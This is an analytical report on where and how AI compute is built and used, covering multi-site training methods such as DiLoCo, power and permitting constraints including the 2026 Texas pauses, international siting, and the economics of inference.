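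Doubling the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in each batch halves the number of steps needed to get through the same data, and so halves the number of times the sites have to synchronise. But beyond a limit called the critical batch size, adding more text to each batch makes the gradient only slightly more accurate, and most of the extra computation is wasted.

This limit makes communication harder as a training system grows, even if the distances stay the same. Once the batch has reached its largest useful size, doubling the number of chips halves the time they spend computing each step, but exchanging data between campuses takes as long as before. A link that is fast enough for two campuses of 100,000 chips each may therefore be too slow for two campuses of a million each.

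### A ten-gigawatt run over 23 sites

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, published in October 2025, applies this reasoning to a hypothetical run much larger than any so far. It identifies 23 existing gas power plants in the eastern United States with roughly 300 to 800 MW of spare power each. In this scenario, each plant has a data center nearby, and a ring of fibre connects the data centers from Illinois to Pennsylvania and Georgia.

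| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Facility power | 10 GW |
| Hardware | 51,000 Nvidia racks with about 3.7 million chips |
| Model | 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active at a time |
| Training data | 2,000 trillion tokens |
| Computing time | 100 days |
| Network | 4,800 km, with 6,000 Tbit/s in each direction |

The hardware would amount to about 9.3 million H100e, six times as many as Colossus 2 in November 2026 and about a quarter of the world total at that time. The run would take 5 × 10^28 operations, which Epoch AI estimates is 100 times the compute for Grok 4, then the largest training run.

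Epoch AI assumes that the critical batch size grows with the square root of the amount of training data and arrives at 1.1 billion tokens. The run then has about 1.8 million steps, and each can take up to 4.8 seconds if the run is to finish in 100 days. For synchronisation between sites to add less than 5% to the training time, it must take less than a quarter of a second per step.

With 23 sites and a 72-trillion-parameter model, each site must send about 2,200 terabits per step, according to the formula. Each site can send to both of its neighbours in the ring at once, which gives it a total bandwidth of 12,000 terabits per second, so sending takes 0.18 seconds. The signal takes another 0.024 seconds to travel around the ring. Epoch AI puts the total at 0.22 seconds, which would add at most five days to the run if none of the exchange overlapped with computation.

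The result depends heavily on the batch size, which Epoch AI extrapolated from much smaller runs. With batches of 63 million tokens, the largest DeepSeek-V3 used, the 10 GW run would have 32 million steps of 0.27 seconds each, and synchronising would take almost as long as computing. If the true limit on batch size were half of Epoch AI's estimate, the delay would be about 9%, which a company could probably accept or reduce by laying more fibre.

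Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, with $290 million for laying fibre and $120 million for switches. That is less than 1% of the $90 billion it allows for constructing the data centers, and the racks would cost another $150 billion. The network estimate excludes the optical transceivers at the ends of each fibre channel. At 800 gigabits per second per channel, the ring would need about 345,000 of them. At an assumed price of $5,000 each, they would add $1.7 billion. The network would then cost about five times Epoch AI's estimate, but still less than 1% of the total for buildings and racks.

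Epoch AI concludes that a training run across several sites is technically feasible, but it does not conclude that companies would choose one. More links mean more failures, and a company would need permits in many places. A single campus can also run any training method that a dispersed network can, but the network might be unable to run a future method that needs more communication. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to build the largest campuses they can power and to link several of them only for runs that no single site can support.

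### Nvidia's test over 1,000 km

Nvidia has tried synchronous training between distant sites on a real but much smaller system. Its engineers first trained Nemotron-4 340B, a language model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 chips in one Oracle data center in Chicago. They then split the same number of chips equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. A signal took 21 milliseconds to make the round trip, about twice the minimum for that distance in fiber.

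According to Nvidia, the two sites achieved over 96% of the single site's speed. The chips used 49% of their theoretical capacity, compared with 51% in Chicago alone. Each data center first combined its own gradients. The software then sent the results between the cities in small chunks while the chips kept computing.

Nvidia doesn't report how good the resulting model was, but this is a minor gap because the sites still averaged their gradients at every step, which made the calculation essentially the same as on one site. The test's small scale is a more important limitation. Abilene has about 400,000 chips, over 100 times as many as the test used, and with more chips each step would leave less time to exchange gradients while the chips are still computing. Nvidia also sells the chips and software involved, so it had an interest in a good result.

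### Many local steps, then one exchange

Another approach is to synchronise less often. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a method for this called DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication. It works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same weights, θ.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own data for H steps, using an ordinary optimizer, and ends up with different weights, θ_m.
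3. The sites calculate the average change, Δ = average of (θ − θ_m).
4. A second optimizer uses Δ to update θ, and all sites start the next round from the result.

DiLoCo's second optimizer uses Nesterov momentum, which carries part of the earlier rounds' changes into the current one. This produced better models than subtracting Δ from θ, which would make the new weights the average of all the copies.

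The sites exchange data once every H steps, which cuts traffic by a factor of H. In the trillion-parameter example, an exchange would take 160 seconds over a 100 Gbit/s link, which has one hundredth of the original bandwidth. If each step took 20 seconds and the sites exchanged data every 100 steps, the delay would be 8%, the same as with the faster link and an exchange at every step.

The disadvantage is that the copies drift apart between exchanges, so DiLoCo doesn't produce the same model as ordinary training. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested the method with eight copies of a 150-million-parameter model and one exchange every 500 steps. It reached a perplexity of 15.02 (lower means the model predicts text better), compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same amount of data and computation. Ordinary training with eight times as many smaller steps reached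 14.72 but took eight times as long.

This first comparison may overstate DiLoCo's performance, since Douillard and colleagues tuned the second optimizer but left the ordinary one unchanged. It also covered only models of up to 400 million parameters. Charles and colleagues ran a better test. They tuned both methods separately for models of up to 2.4 billion parameters, used the results to choose settings for larger models, and had the copies exchange updates every 30 steps. The table shows how much DiLoCo's loss, a measure of prediction error, differed from that of ordinary training.

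| Parameters | Two copies | Four copies | Eight copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

A small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in compute. In this study, the loss from ordinary training fell slowly as models grew, in proportion to N^−0.0953, where N is the number of parameters. An ordinary model with 11% fewer parameters would therefore have a 1.1% higher loss. Since Charles and colleagues increased the data in step with model size, that smaller model would take about 20% less compute to train. By this measure, dividing a 2.4-billion-parameter run among eight sites wastes about a fifth of the compute. With four copies at 10 billion parameters, the waste is about 6%.

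The quality gap between DiLoCo and ordinary training shrank as models grew, which is encouraging for much larger runs, but the trend is less clear among the largest models tested. With four copies, the gap was 0.26% at 2.4 billion parameters, 0.18% at 4 billion and 0.29% at 10 billion. Charles and colleagues had fitted separate curves to the smaller models, and these predicted that four copies would do slightly better than ordinary training by 10 billion. With two copies, DiLoCo did better than ordinary training at all three sizes.

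In the simulation for the 405-billion-parameter Llama model, the required bandwidth falls from 324 Gbit/s with ordinary training to 34 Gbit/s with an exchange every 100 steps and 13 Gbit/s with an exchange every 300. Charles and colleagues didn't train a model of that size with DiLoCo, so these figures cover training speed but not the quality of the resulting model.

### The 2025 and 2026 versions

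The original method still needs a fast link for short periods, because the sites send the whole model at once and then wait. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) divides the weights into fragments and sends them at different times, which lowers peak traffic. The sites also keep training while a fragment is being sent and merge the result a few steps later.

With either version, a site that is slow or has broken down still delays the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes most of this waiting. Each group of chips trains continuously and sends fragments to a coordinating program that runs on ordinary processors. The program waits briefly for late fragments, combines those it has, and gives more weight to groups that have processed more text. A group that has been offline can rejoin later.

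In a test with two generations of Google's chips, which ran at different speeds, the model averaged 25.7 on image tasks when the program went ahead as soon as one group had reported, and 37.6 when it waited for all eight groups. Adding a short grace period to the first method raised its score to 37.0 without leaving any chips idle.

Douillard, Rush and colleagues also simulated chip failures in a system of 1.2 million chips. If each chip fails once a year on average, one fails every 26 seconds. Eight decoupled groups of chips would spend 88% of the available time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training if it could continue with fewer chips after each failure, and 27% if it had to stop. Google's public announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), gives only the comparison with 27%, which makes the improvement look larger.

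In tests with a real 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens, DiLoCo's quality was close to that of ordinary training. The two models averaged 69.8 and 70.1 on text tasks and 58.8 and 58.7 on image tasks. After both went through the same further training, the DiLoCo model scored lower on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge (18.6 against 21.4), but higher on a mathematics test (35.4 against 23.8). Differences this large in both directions look more like chance than a consistent loss of quality, but results from a few small models aren't enough to be sure.

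### The largest models so far

The largest model in Google's published tests has 12 billion parameters. Douillard reports that Google trained it across four regions of the United States over links of only 2 to 5 Gbit/s, and that training ran more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation would have allowed. Sending one full copy of the weights over these links takes 38 to 96 seconds. Google's models trained with this method averaged 64.1% on benchmarks, against 64.4% with conventional training.

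These models are small by current standards. Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model whose training details Epoch AI knew in 2025, has 2 trillion parameters. The gap in compute is wider, since Google's 5-billion-parameter test took about 3 × 10^22 operations, roughly one three-thousandth of the 10^26 in a recent training run for a leading model. These tests do not show whether the small loss of quality would disappear or grow at full scale.

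Volunteers have used related methods to train models over the public internet. The startup Prime Intellect coordinated the training of INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on contributed machines around the world. A later project, Consilience, set out to train a model with 40 billion parameters. Supporters of these projects mostly want to keep AI open and prevent a few companies from controlling it.

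Home internet connections severely limit such projects. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* gives a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second. At that rate, one copy of a 10-billion-parameter model takes about 45 minutes to send, and a trillion-parameter model takes three days. Compression and less frequent exchanges help, and Epoch AI considers internet training technically feasible even at the scale of the leading models. The compute used in such runs is growing about 20-fold a year, but Epoch AI thinks volunteers are unlikely to gather as many chips as the leading companies this decade. That would leave the large companies as the main users of multi-site training.

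### What Google and Microsoft do

According to Epoch AI, Google trained Gemini 2.5, released in 2025, across nearby data centers using data parallelism. From the likely size of the run, Epoch AI infers that the chips were in two to four buildings and drew between 20 and 200 MW. It suggests that the buildings could all have been on the New Albany campus in Ohio.

Google's clusters of sites in Ohio and around Omaha would suit this kind of training. Lancaster is about 45 km from New Albany, so fibre between them would add only about 0.2 milliseconds each way. With enough bandwidth, Google could use its three Ohio sites almost as if they were one campus, which is a reason to count them together when measuring training capacity.

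DiLoCo could extend this to sites much farther apart. Miller (2026), in *Google Explores Distributed AI Training*, reports that Google is studying how to train on idle chips across its global network. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes an experiment that trained a small model on four groups of chips throughout and added twelve more when they were available. The extra chips cut training time by 38%, compared with 20% for ordinary training, which lost more time adding and synchronising them.

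Microsoft plans to train over longer distances from the start. It is building a network between its largest AI campuses for what it calls "large-scale distributed training across multiple, geographically diverse Azure regions" (Azure is its cloud service). The network is meant to join the Fairwater sites, including those in Wisconsin and Atlanta. These two are a little over 1,000 km apart, about the same distance as in Nvidia's test, so latency should not prevent Microsoft from training one model across both. The plan doesn't show that Microsoft has already done so.

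Long links also need suitable equipment. As Nvidia points out when describing its own products, conventional long-distance networks were designed mainly to make sure data arrived. Synchronous training also needs the data to arrive on time, since one late piece can hold up every chip. SpaceXAI's reported trouble connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centers suggests linking sites can be difficult even for an experienced company. If the problem was between the two Memphis sites, distance can't explain it, because fibre within one city delays a signal by well under a millisecond.

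### Why reinforcement learning is easier to spread

The discussion so far covers pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of existing text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to improve the model's answers. The model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training then makes the successful approaches more likely.

Much of the work is producing the attempts, which is inference. Each copy of the model can work on its own problems without exchanging anything with the others, so a site needs only enough chips to run the model. For a model with a trillion parameters, that can be less than one of Nvidia's standard racks. If a site fails, the others continue and the company gets fewer attempts.

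The text that the sites send back is also small. A billion tokens at four bytes each come to 32 gigabits, one five-hundredth of the 16 terabits in a trillion-parameter gradient. The larger transfer is the updated weights, which must be sent to every site from time to time. A full copy takes 160 seconds over a 100 Gbit/s link, and the chips can keep working with the old version while it arrives. Attempts from an old version are less useful, however, so the updates can't be too rare.

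Calculating gradients and updating the weights still requires fast connections. A company could therefore update the model at one large campus and generate attempts at many smaller sites. Prime Intellect tried a version of this with contributed machines for INTELLECT-2. Epoch AI expects that much of the compute in a future 10 GW system would go to reinforcement learning and generating training data, and it considers pure pretraining as the harder case in its 23-site study.

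### More sites, or larger systems?

Multi-site training could make AI compute less concentrated by letting companies build several smaller data centers where they would otherwise have built one huge campus. The 23-site network is the clearest example. Two pairs of its power plants, one in Georgia and one in New Jersey, are each about a kilometre apart or less. Under Epoch AI's usual 10 km guideline, each pair would count as one site, so the network would have 21 sites and an effective number of about 18, compared with 1 for a single 10 GW campus.

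These data centers would still be large. The New Jersey pair would have about 895 MW of facility power, or about 660 MW of IT power at Epoch AI's assumed overhead, slightly more than Fairwater Atlanta had in November 2026. Even the smallest site would have over 200 MW of IT power, twice the rough threshold for Epoch AI's database of large sites. A network like this would be less concentrated than one giant campus, but satellite imagery could still reveal every site.

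Alternatively, companies could build the same giant campuses as before and also connect them. The Fairwater network fits this pattern better, as does Epoch AI's forecast that companies will link sites only when a single one isn't enough. In that case, the largest training system would grow without any chips changing location. Counted as one system, Fairwater Atlanta and the first Wisconsin building would have about 1 GW of IT power, or 2.9% of the world total, which is still less than Colossus 2 has. The effective number of sites worldwide would fall only from 180 to about 170.

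The evidence so far favours this second reading for pretraining, because the companies working on long-distance training are also building some of the largest campuses. The case for dispersal is stronger for reinforcement learning, since smaller sites can do much of the work. Training on idle chips would also spread a single model's computation more widely, but it would not change where the chips are.

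Ownership of compute may change even less than its location. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue that there might be more data centers but still only about a dozen owners. They therefore think some policy researchers overstate the risk that governments would lose track of who can train powerful models if companies no longer needed huge sites. A government that wanted to monitor training could ask those companies for records.

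How the sites synchronise affects how much the loss of one disrupts a training run. With ordinary data parallelism, cutting off one of 23 sites would stop the whole run until engineers removed that site, even if it had only a twentieth of the chips. With Decoupled DiLoCo, the other sites would continue training. A government that seized one campus would therefore be much less able to stop the model's training elsewhere.

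## Power, land and permits

Even when a training run is spread over several campuses, each large site draws hundreds of megawatts, which few local grids have to spare. The search for that power largely determines where companies build and how big the campuses get.

### How a campus gets a gigawatt

Most operators would prefer to use the public grid. The developer applies to the local utility, which studies whether its lines and power plants can handle the extra load and may have to build more. High-voltage lines then bring the electricity to a substation at the campus, where transformers lower the voltage, and smaller lines carry the electricity to the buildings.

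The wait for a grid connection is one to three years in the United States as a whole, up to seven in northern Virginia and up to ten in the Netherlands, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). Delivery of a large transformer in North America now takes more than two years, and sometimes five.

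A company can avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating electricity on site, known as behind-the-meter power, usually with gas turbines or piston engines. Getting the equipment takes one to two years in the United States, and the electricity usually costs more than the grid's. The operator also needs spare generators, and often batteries, to keep power steady when a machine stops. Diesel generators provide backup, but American pollution rules make it hard to run them for long. According to Epoch AI, a gigawatt of them could within a few hours emit 100 tons of pollutants, the annual threshold for much stricter permits.

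The Abilene campus uses both gas and grid power. Its 350 MW gas plant could run two of the eight buildings, or 30% of the campus at full load. This allowed the developer to start with gas and add grid power as the campus grew. The plan for Microsoft's site next door includes a 900 MW plant, which would match that site's capacity. Together, the two on-site plants would equal about 60% of the capacity of the whole complex.

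The largest campuses are starting to contradict the view of Phillips-Robins and colleagues that on-site gas is a temporary solution for most projects, suited to hundreds of megawatts rather than gigawatts. Colossus 2 already relies on more than a gigawatt of on-site generation. *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) reports that Microsoft also has a 20-year deal with the oil company Chevron for 2.67 GW of gas power in Reeves County, Texas. Chevron expects to supply power from 2028 but has not yet made its final investment decision. The contract's length suggests that Microsoft sees the plant as more than a temporary solution.

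### Why speed matters more than price

On-site gas power is attractive despite its cost because a finished data center earns far more than it spends on electricity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100 MW American data center with Nvidia Blackwell chips over 12 years and calculated how much value it would lose if conditions changed.

| Change | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
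| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| Moderate tariff on servers | $172 million |
| Electricity price rises by 25% | $110 million |

A one-year delay reduces the modeled data center's value of roughly $10 billion by about 5.5%. The loss is smaller than a year's revenue because the owner still receives most of that money, but later, when it is worth less. The owner may also have to pay interest during the delay on buildings that earn nothing. At full capacity, the center earns nearly $200 million a month. Running 100 MW nonstop for a year costs about $66 million at the assumed price of 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, so one month's revenue would pay for about three years of electricity.

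Actual rents can be higher than those in the model. Google's contract with SpaceX comes to about $385 million a month per 100 MW of IT power, if the chips draw as much power as those in the first cluster at Colossus 2. At such prices, a delay would cost more than in the model.

The ranking of the losses is more reliable than the exact amounts. In the model, the first six months of delay cost $353 million, the next six only $190 million, and the six after that $334 million, which is an odd pattern for delays of equal length. But the ranking depends on strong demand for AI. If the price of compute fell sharply, profit margins would shrink and the price of electricity would matter more.

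### What favours large sites

Once a developer has found a place with enough power, it has good reasons to keep building there. Epoch AI suggests that one 5 GW data center might cost less than five of 1 GW each, partly because the developer needs regulatory approval in only one place. The buildings can also share a substation, roads and gas pipelines.

Repeating the same design saves time. OpenAI's first building at Abilene took 13 months, and the other seven probably opened over the following 13 months. A developer that moved to a new location after each building would have to get new permits, build new roads and find a new source of power each time.

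Land is a very small part of a campus's cost. The median asking price in Taylor County, which includes most of Abilene, is $10,825 an acre, according to Kern, more than double the average for rural Texas. At that price, the Abilene campus's 875 acres would cost $9.5 million, or 0.03% of the $31 billion Epoch AI estimates for the whole project. Even a price ten times higher would barely change the total, so developers can afford to buy spare land for later buildings. Large plots with access to power are much harder to find than cheap plots.

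### What limits their size

The queue for grid connections encourages developers to build their own power plants. In Texas, large users have asked ERCOT, which operates most of the state's grid, for 474 GW, more than five times the grid's record demand. Much of this is speculative, and the state's chief utility regulator has said that a lot of it will never come. A 2025 law, Senate Bill 6, requires applicants to prove that they control a site, pay for most of the grid upgrades they need and disclose any duplicate requests in Texas. They must also accept disconnection in an emergency, which gives even a grid-connected campus a reason to have its own generators.

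A shortage of turbines limits how many campuses can power themselves. GE Vernova, one of the largest manufacturers, is sold out through 2028, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Turbines of about 50 MW or more take two to three years or longer to arrive, and a gigawatt requires 20 machines of that size, not counting spares. Smaller turbines arrive sooner, so a company could install many of them on one campus, as SpaceXAI did in Memphis, or build smaller sites wherever the grid has spare capacity. The shortage could therefore spread compute across more sites, but it also favors the few companies that ordered early.

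The number of plants announced is a poor guide to how many will open. RBC Capital Markets, an investment bank, counted about 38 GW of planned on-site gas power in Texas, according to Kern. Three of the projects, including Fermi's Project Matador, have no customers yet.

Financing limits total construction more than the size of each site, since a gigawatt costs roughly the same whether it is in one place or five, and a developer can pay for a campus one building at a time. Lenders could still object to having so much money in one place, and financing talks were one reported reason why Oracle and OpenAI dropped their expansion at Abilene. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the five hyperscalers' investment would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter, but in an August study of Anthropic it concluded that money was unlikely to be the next obstacle to growth.

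The risk of an outage is the clearest reason to spread compute across sites. Buildings on one campus share the same weather and often the same substation or pipeline, and a campus without a grid connection has no outside supply if its power plant fails. Cold weather has already shut down buildings at Abilene. So far, companies have usually guarded against outages by having several large campuses rather than many small ones. This protects a company against an outage at one site, but each campus can still be as large as its power supply allows.

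### The Texas pause

On August 3, 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott paused new grid connections for data centers until ERCOT had audited the projects in its queue. ERCOT said it could stop only projects that requested at least 75 MW, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers* (2026). Projects that were building their own power plants and did not need the ERCOT grid were exempt. The pause also did not cover parts of East Texas, the Panhandle and El Paso, which are on other grids.

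These exemptions let developers avoid the pause by building small or generating their own electricity. Dividing a gigawatt into projects below 75 MW would take at least 14 projects, each with its own land and grid connection. A private gas plant was more practical for a company that wanted a gigawatt, and Chevron's project for Microsoft could go ahead because it needed no grid connection. In August, the pause therefore favoured self-powered campuses more than smaller, dispersed projects.

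On September 21, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality to stop issuing permits for data center projects, according to National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026). The commission said it had paused air and water permits for infrastructure that directly supports data centers. The pause also affected sites that generate their own power, because a gas plant needs an air permit.

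Enforcement was uneven. The advocacy groups Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance reported that the commission had mailed preliminary approvals for three gas-fired projects within days of the order. Abbott's press secretary replied that no permits had been approved. The groups also noticed that some construction permits were still going through. The commission said it had suspended those and then shut down its automated filing system, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

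The permit pause lasted eight weeks. The commission resumed normal reviews on November 16, after Abbott's office told it that ERCOT had finished gathering information about the effects on communities. The first permit afterwards appears to have gone to SpaceX for a $24 billion data center at Starbase, its base in South Texas. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* describes it as an air pollution permit. The article also says that ERCOT had completed its audit, but this seems to be wrong, since La Nación reports that ERCOT plans to present its full findings on December 10 and discuss them with regulators a week later. ERCOT had answers from 93% of 465 projects by November 5.

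In late November, developers could again get permits for gas plants, but grid connections were still paused pending the audit. This favoured sites with their own power, as in August. The situation may change because Abbott lost the November 3 election to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office on January 19. She has promised an immediate moratorium until legislators pass stricter rules. Its effect on campuses will depend on whether it exempts those that generate their own power.

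The pause did not stop construction already under way. The last two OpenAI buildings at Abilene probably opened midway through the pause.

### Local refusals

*Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August 2026, most American states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause data center construction. The best-known case is Loudoun County in northern Virginia, which has 245 data centers in operation or under construction. The county has stopped accepting applications for new data centers and substations for 12 months from September 15, 2026, according to the Russian-language ServerNews trade report *Округ Лаудон в «Аллее дата-центров» ввёл годовой мораторий на подачу заявок*. It did so even though it expects data centers to provide $1.3 billion, or 40% of its revenue, in 2027.

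Hosting a campus has drawbacks that help explain the opposition. In Abilene, average rent rose nearly 50% in a year to almost $2,600 a month, according to Zillow figures reported by Kern. Oracle representatives promised 1,000 long-term jobs, but the Texas Tribune reported that the campus needed about 100 people to run it. The city has also gained sales tax revenue, which was up 34% through May.

Local bans have stopped little construction so far. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* puts the affected capacity at 2.3 GW, about 6% of the 38 GW expected to open in 2027. A count of delayed projects excludes those that companies abandon or never propose. In late October, for example, Amazon abandoned a large data center in Loudoun because county officials opposed it. Some bans are also short-lived. Hill County in Texas reversed its moratorium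 after a developer threatened to sue, and Texas counties cannot impose one without the state's permission.

A county that refuses a campus gives the company a reason to look elsewhere, but not to split the campus into smaller sites, since ten sites could mean persuading ten local governments. Generating power on site does not exempt a campus from a ban on data centers, and gas turbines add complaints about noise and pollution. Opposition is more likely to move large campuses to remote places than to break them up. Reeves County, where Chevron plans its plant, has about 4,000 households in 2,600 square miles.

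### Where the campuses are

Texas has 15 of the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracked on November 30, 2026. Ohio and Virginia have seven each, and Nebraska and Iowa have four each. Together these five states have 37% of the sites.

Counting sites understates the importance of states with one or two giant campuses. Colossus 2, New Carlisle and Fairwater Atlanta have 19% of the tracked IT power, but Tennessee, Indiana and Georgia are not among the five states with the most sites. Epoch AI tracks only seven sites in Virginia, although Loudoun County has 245 existing or unfinished data centers. Most of those probably do ordinary computing, but any untracked ones that also contain AI chips would add to Virginia's share.

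The United States had about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing capacity in 2025, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, compared with 14% in China and less than 5% in the European Union. The three-quarters figure comes from an incomplete supercomputer dataset by Pilz and colleagues. The dataset missed many Google TPUs in the United States, which lowers the US share, but it probably also missed many Chinese systems, which would raise it.

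Europe's lag is too large for such errors to explain. In June 2026, all of its major publicly reported AI data centers combined seemed to have less compute than the New Carlisle campus. Gaps in the data matter more for smaller countries. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also wrote that Australia had no major AI site in operation, but Epoch AI's data now include a 41 MW installation in Melbourne.

The size of national grids helps explain this distribution. Epoch AI estimated that American AI data centers would need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of average electricity generation in the United States and 2.5% in China, but 25% in Japan, 50% in France and 90% in Britain. A medium-sized country could host one or two gigawatt-scale campuses but would struggle to power an industry as large as America's.

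Countries also differ in how quickly data centers can start operating. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a data center takes 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates and 24 in the United States, compared with 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The American figure assumes a favorable state such as Texas. In their financial model, the United States ranks second of ten countries, after the Emirates, but an extra year's delay would drop it to fifth. A long moratorium in Texas could therefore send some projects abroad as well as to other states.

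### China, Malaysia and the Emirates

Epoch AI reported on November 6, 2026 that Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the compute of Colossus 2. The comparison used about 81,000 H100 equivalents for Horinger and, it seems, 1.1 million for Colossus 2. Using the later estimate of 1.475 million for Colossus 2 lowers the figure to 5.5%.

Horinger is closer to Colossus 2 in power than in computing capacity. Its 170 MW is 14% of the late-November figure for Colossus 2, but its Huawei chips provide only about 480 H100e per megawatt, compared with nearly 1,200 at Colossus 2. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that China has enough power and land to run every chip it can plausibly make. If so, chip supply limits Chinese campuses more than electricity does.

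Horinger has also grown slowly. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first AI building was running by June 2025, according to Epoch AI. A second followed in May 2026 and a third in August, almost three years after the work began. Epoch AI expects the campus to have 351 MW and 141,000 H100e in early 2028, which would be less than a tenth of Colossus 2's current compute. According to an unconfirmed report, the Horinger campus could eventually have up to 50 buildings.

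China's largest AI site could be bigger than any Epoch AI has found, so the 7% figure compares two particular sites rather than two countries.

Malaysia has at least two large sites, DayOne Nusajaya and DayOne Kempas, both in the south near Singapore. Nusajaya has nearly three times the power capacity of Horinger. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, new data centers in Malaysia typically wait less than three years for a grid connection, which is similar to the wait in much of the United States.

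The United Arab Emirates can build quickly because officials can tell state-owned utilities to put AI projects first. Its main weakness is war. An Iranian drone struck an Amazon data center during the 2026 conflict, and Iran's military has threatened OpenAI's planned campus in Abu Dhabi. By one estimate, $100 million of war insurance in the Gulf costs $5 million, 19 times as much as before.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated how the war could affect the value of a data center in the Emirates. In their baseline, which ignores the war, it is worth 3.5% more than one in the United States. It would be worth 1.7% less with a short war and a six-month delay, and 7.8% less if a long war caused a year's delay, which would drop the country to sixth place. These scenarios are guesses about an unfinished conflict, but they suggest that security could matter as much as cheap power or fast permits.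 A company worried about attacks could build elsewhere or divide its capacity among several countries.

### A forecast of grid stress

Research on where companies will build next is still weak. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, forecast the locations and electricity use of data centers belonging to Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle up to 2030. They collected company reports, government documents and news articles from 2015 to 2025 and asked a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, to predict where each company would expand. Part of the method was a score for each region:

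probability = (sentiment × relevance) ÷ sum of (sentiment × relevance) over all regions

Sentiment measures how positive the texts are about a region, and relevance measures how well they match the search. The language model also estimated the number of chips at each site, their power and their hours of use. Chen and colleagues used these estimates to calculate electricity demand, then divided each region's total by its expected generating capacity. They call the result the Power Stress Index and treat values above 0.25 as high.

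The forecast puts more than 90% of the six companies' AI compute in North America, Western Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, but this is weak evidence of concentration because those regions contain most of the world's large economies. More usefully, it attributes nearly two-thirds of the projected electricity demand to fewer than ten American states and foreign countries. The index approaches 0.5 in Ireland and exceeds 0.25 in Oregon, but stays below 0.10 in Texas, Japan and Australia.

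Several of the study's choices make these numbers unreliable. Sentiment can be negative, so the formula can produce a negative probability. The tone of a press release is poor evidence of where a company can get a gigawatt of power. The study leaves out SpaceXAI and every Chinese company, so it cannot show how important Memphis or Inner Mongolia will be. It assumes that new AI demand grows by 15 to 35% a year, whereas the combined power rating of the world's AI chips grew 2.7-fold in the year to September 2025.

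Chen and colleagues describe the Texas grid as well able to absorb new data centers and praise its efficient connection process, but four months later the state paused new connections. Statewide averages can also hide local shortages. In West Texas, average demand grew 12.3% in 2025, twice the statewide rate, according to the regulators' market monitor, as quoted by Kern. An ERCOT executive testified in July 2026 that the oil-producing Permian Basin could have rolling blackouts by the summer of 2027. Utilities have proposed new high-voltage lines to the region, but 30 state representatives from both parties have asked regulators to reject them. Without those lines, a large campus there would have to burn local gas on site.

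## Inference in data centers and on personal devices

Training works best on chips that are close together, but inference, which means running the finished model for users, does not require this. One rack can hold a very large model and serve thousands of people at once, so companies could spread inference over many small data centers and run some of it on phones and laptops. Data centers still handle most requests to language models, and at least some of that work runs on the largest campuses.

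### How a model answers a request

A language model handles a request in two stages. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once and saves intermediate results in a memory store called the KV cache (for "keys and values"). During decoding, it produces the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it.

Prefill mostly requires arithmetic, because the chips can read a weight from memory once and use it for every token in the prompt. Decoding mostly requires fast memory, because the chips have to read the weights again for each new token. The speed of decoding therefore has a simple upper limit:

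tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

This limit applies to both data center racks and phones. The main difference is that a rack can serve hundreds of people each time it reads the weights.

### Why sharing chips is cheap

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses the example of Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi is open-weight, so anyone can download and run it. Its trillion weights take up 500 GB at four bits each. The model is divided into specialised sub-networks, so producing one token for one user requires only 32 billion weights, or 16 GB. With about 100 or more simultaneous users, nearly every weight is needed for somebody's token.

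The table applies Epoch AI's figures to 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers. Each step also requires about 0.28 GB of cached results per user.

| Users at once | Data read per step | Data read per token produced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 GB | 16 GB |
| 100 | 528 GB | 5.3 GB |
| 870 | 742 GB | 0.85 GB |

With 870 users, the rack reads about a nineteenth as much data per token as it would with one user. Beyond that point, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and adding users slows everyone down without increasing total output. Longer prompts lower this threshold. With 25,000 tokens, typical of a request from an AI coding agent, the threshold is about 130 users.

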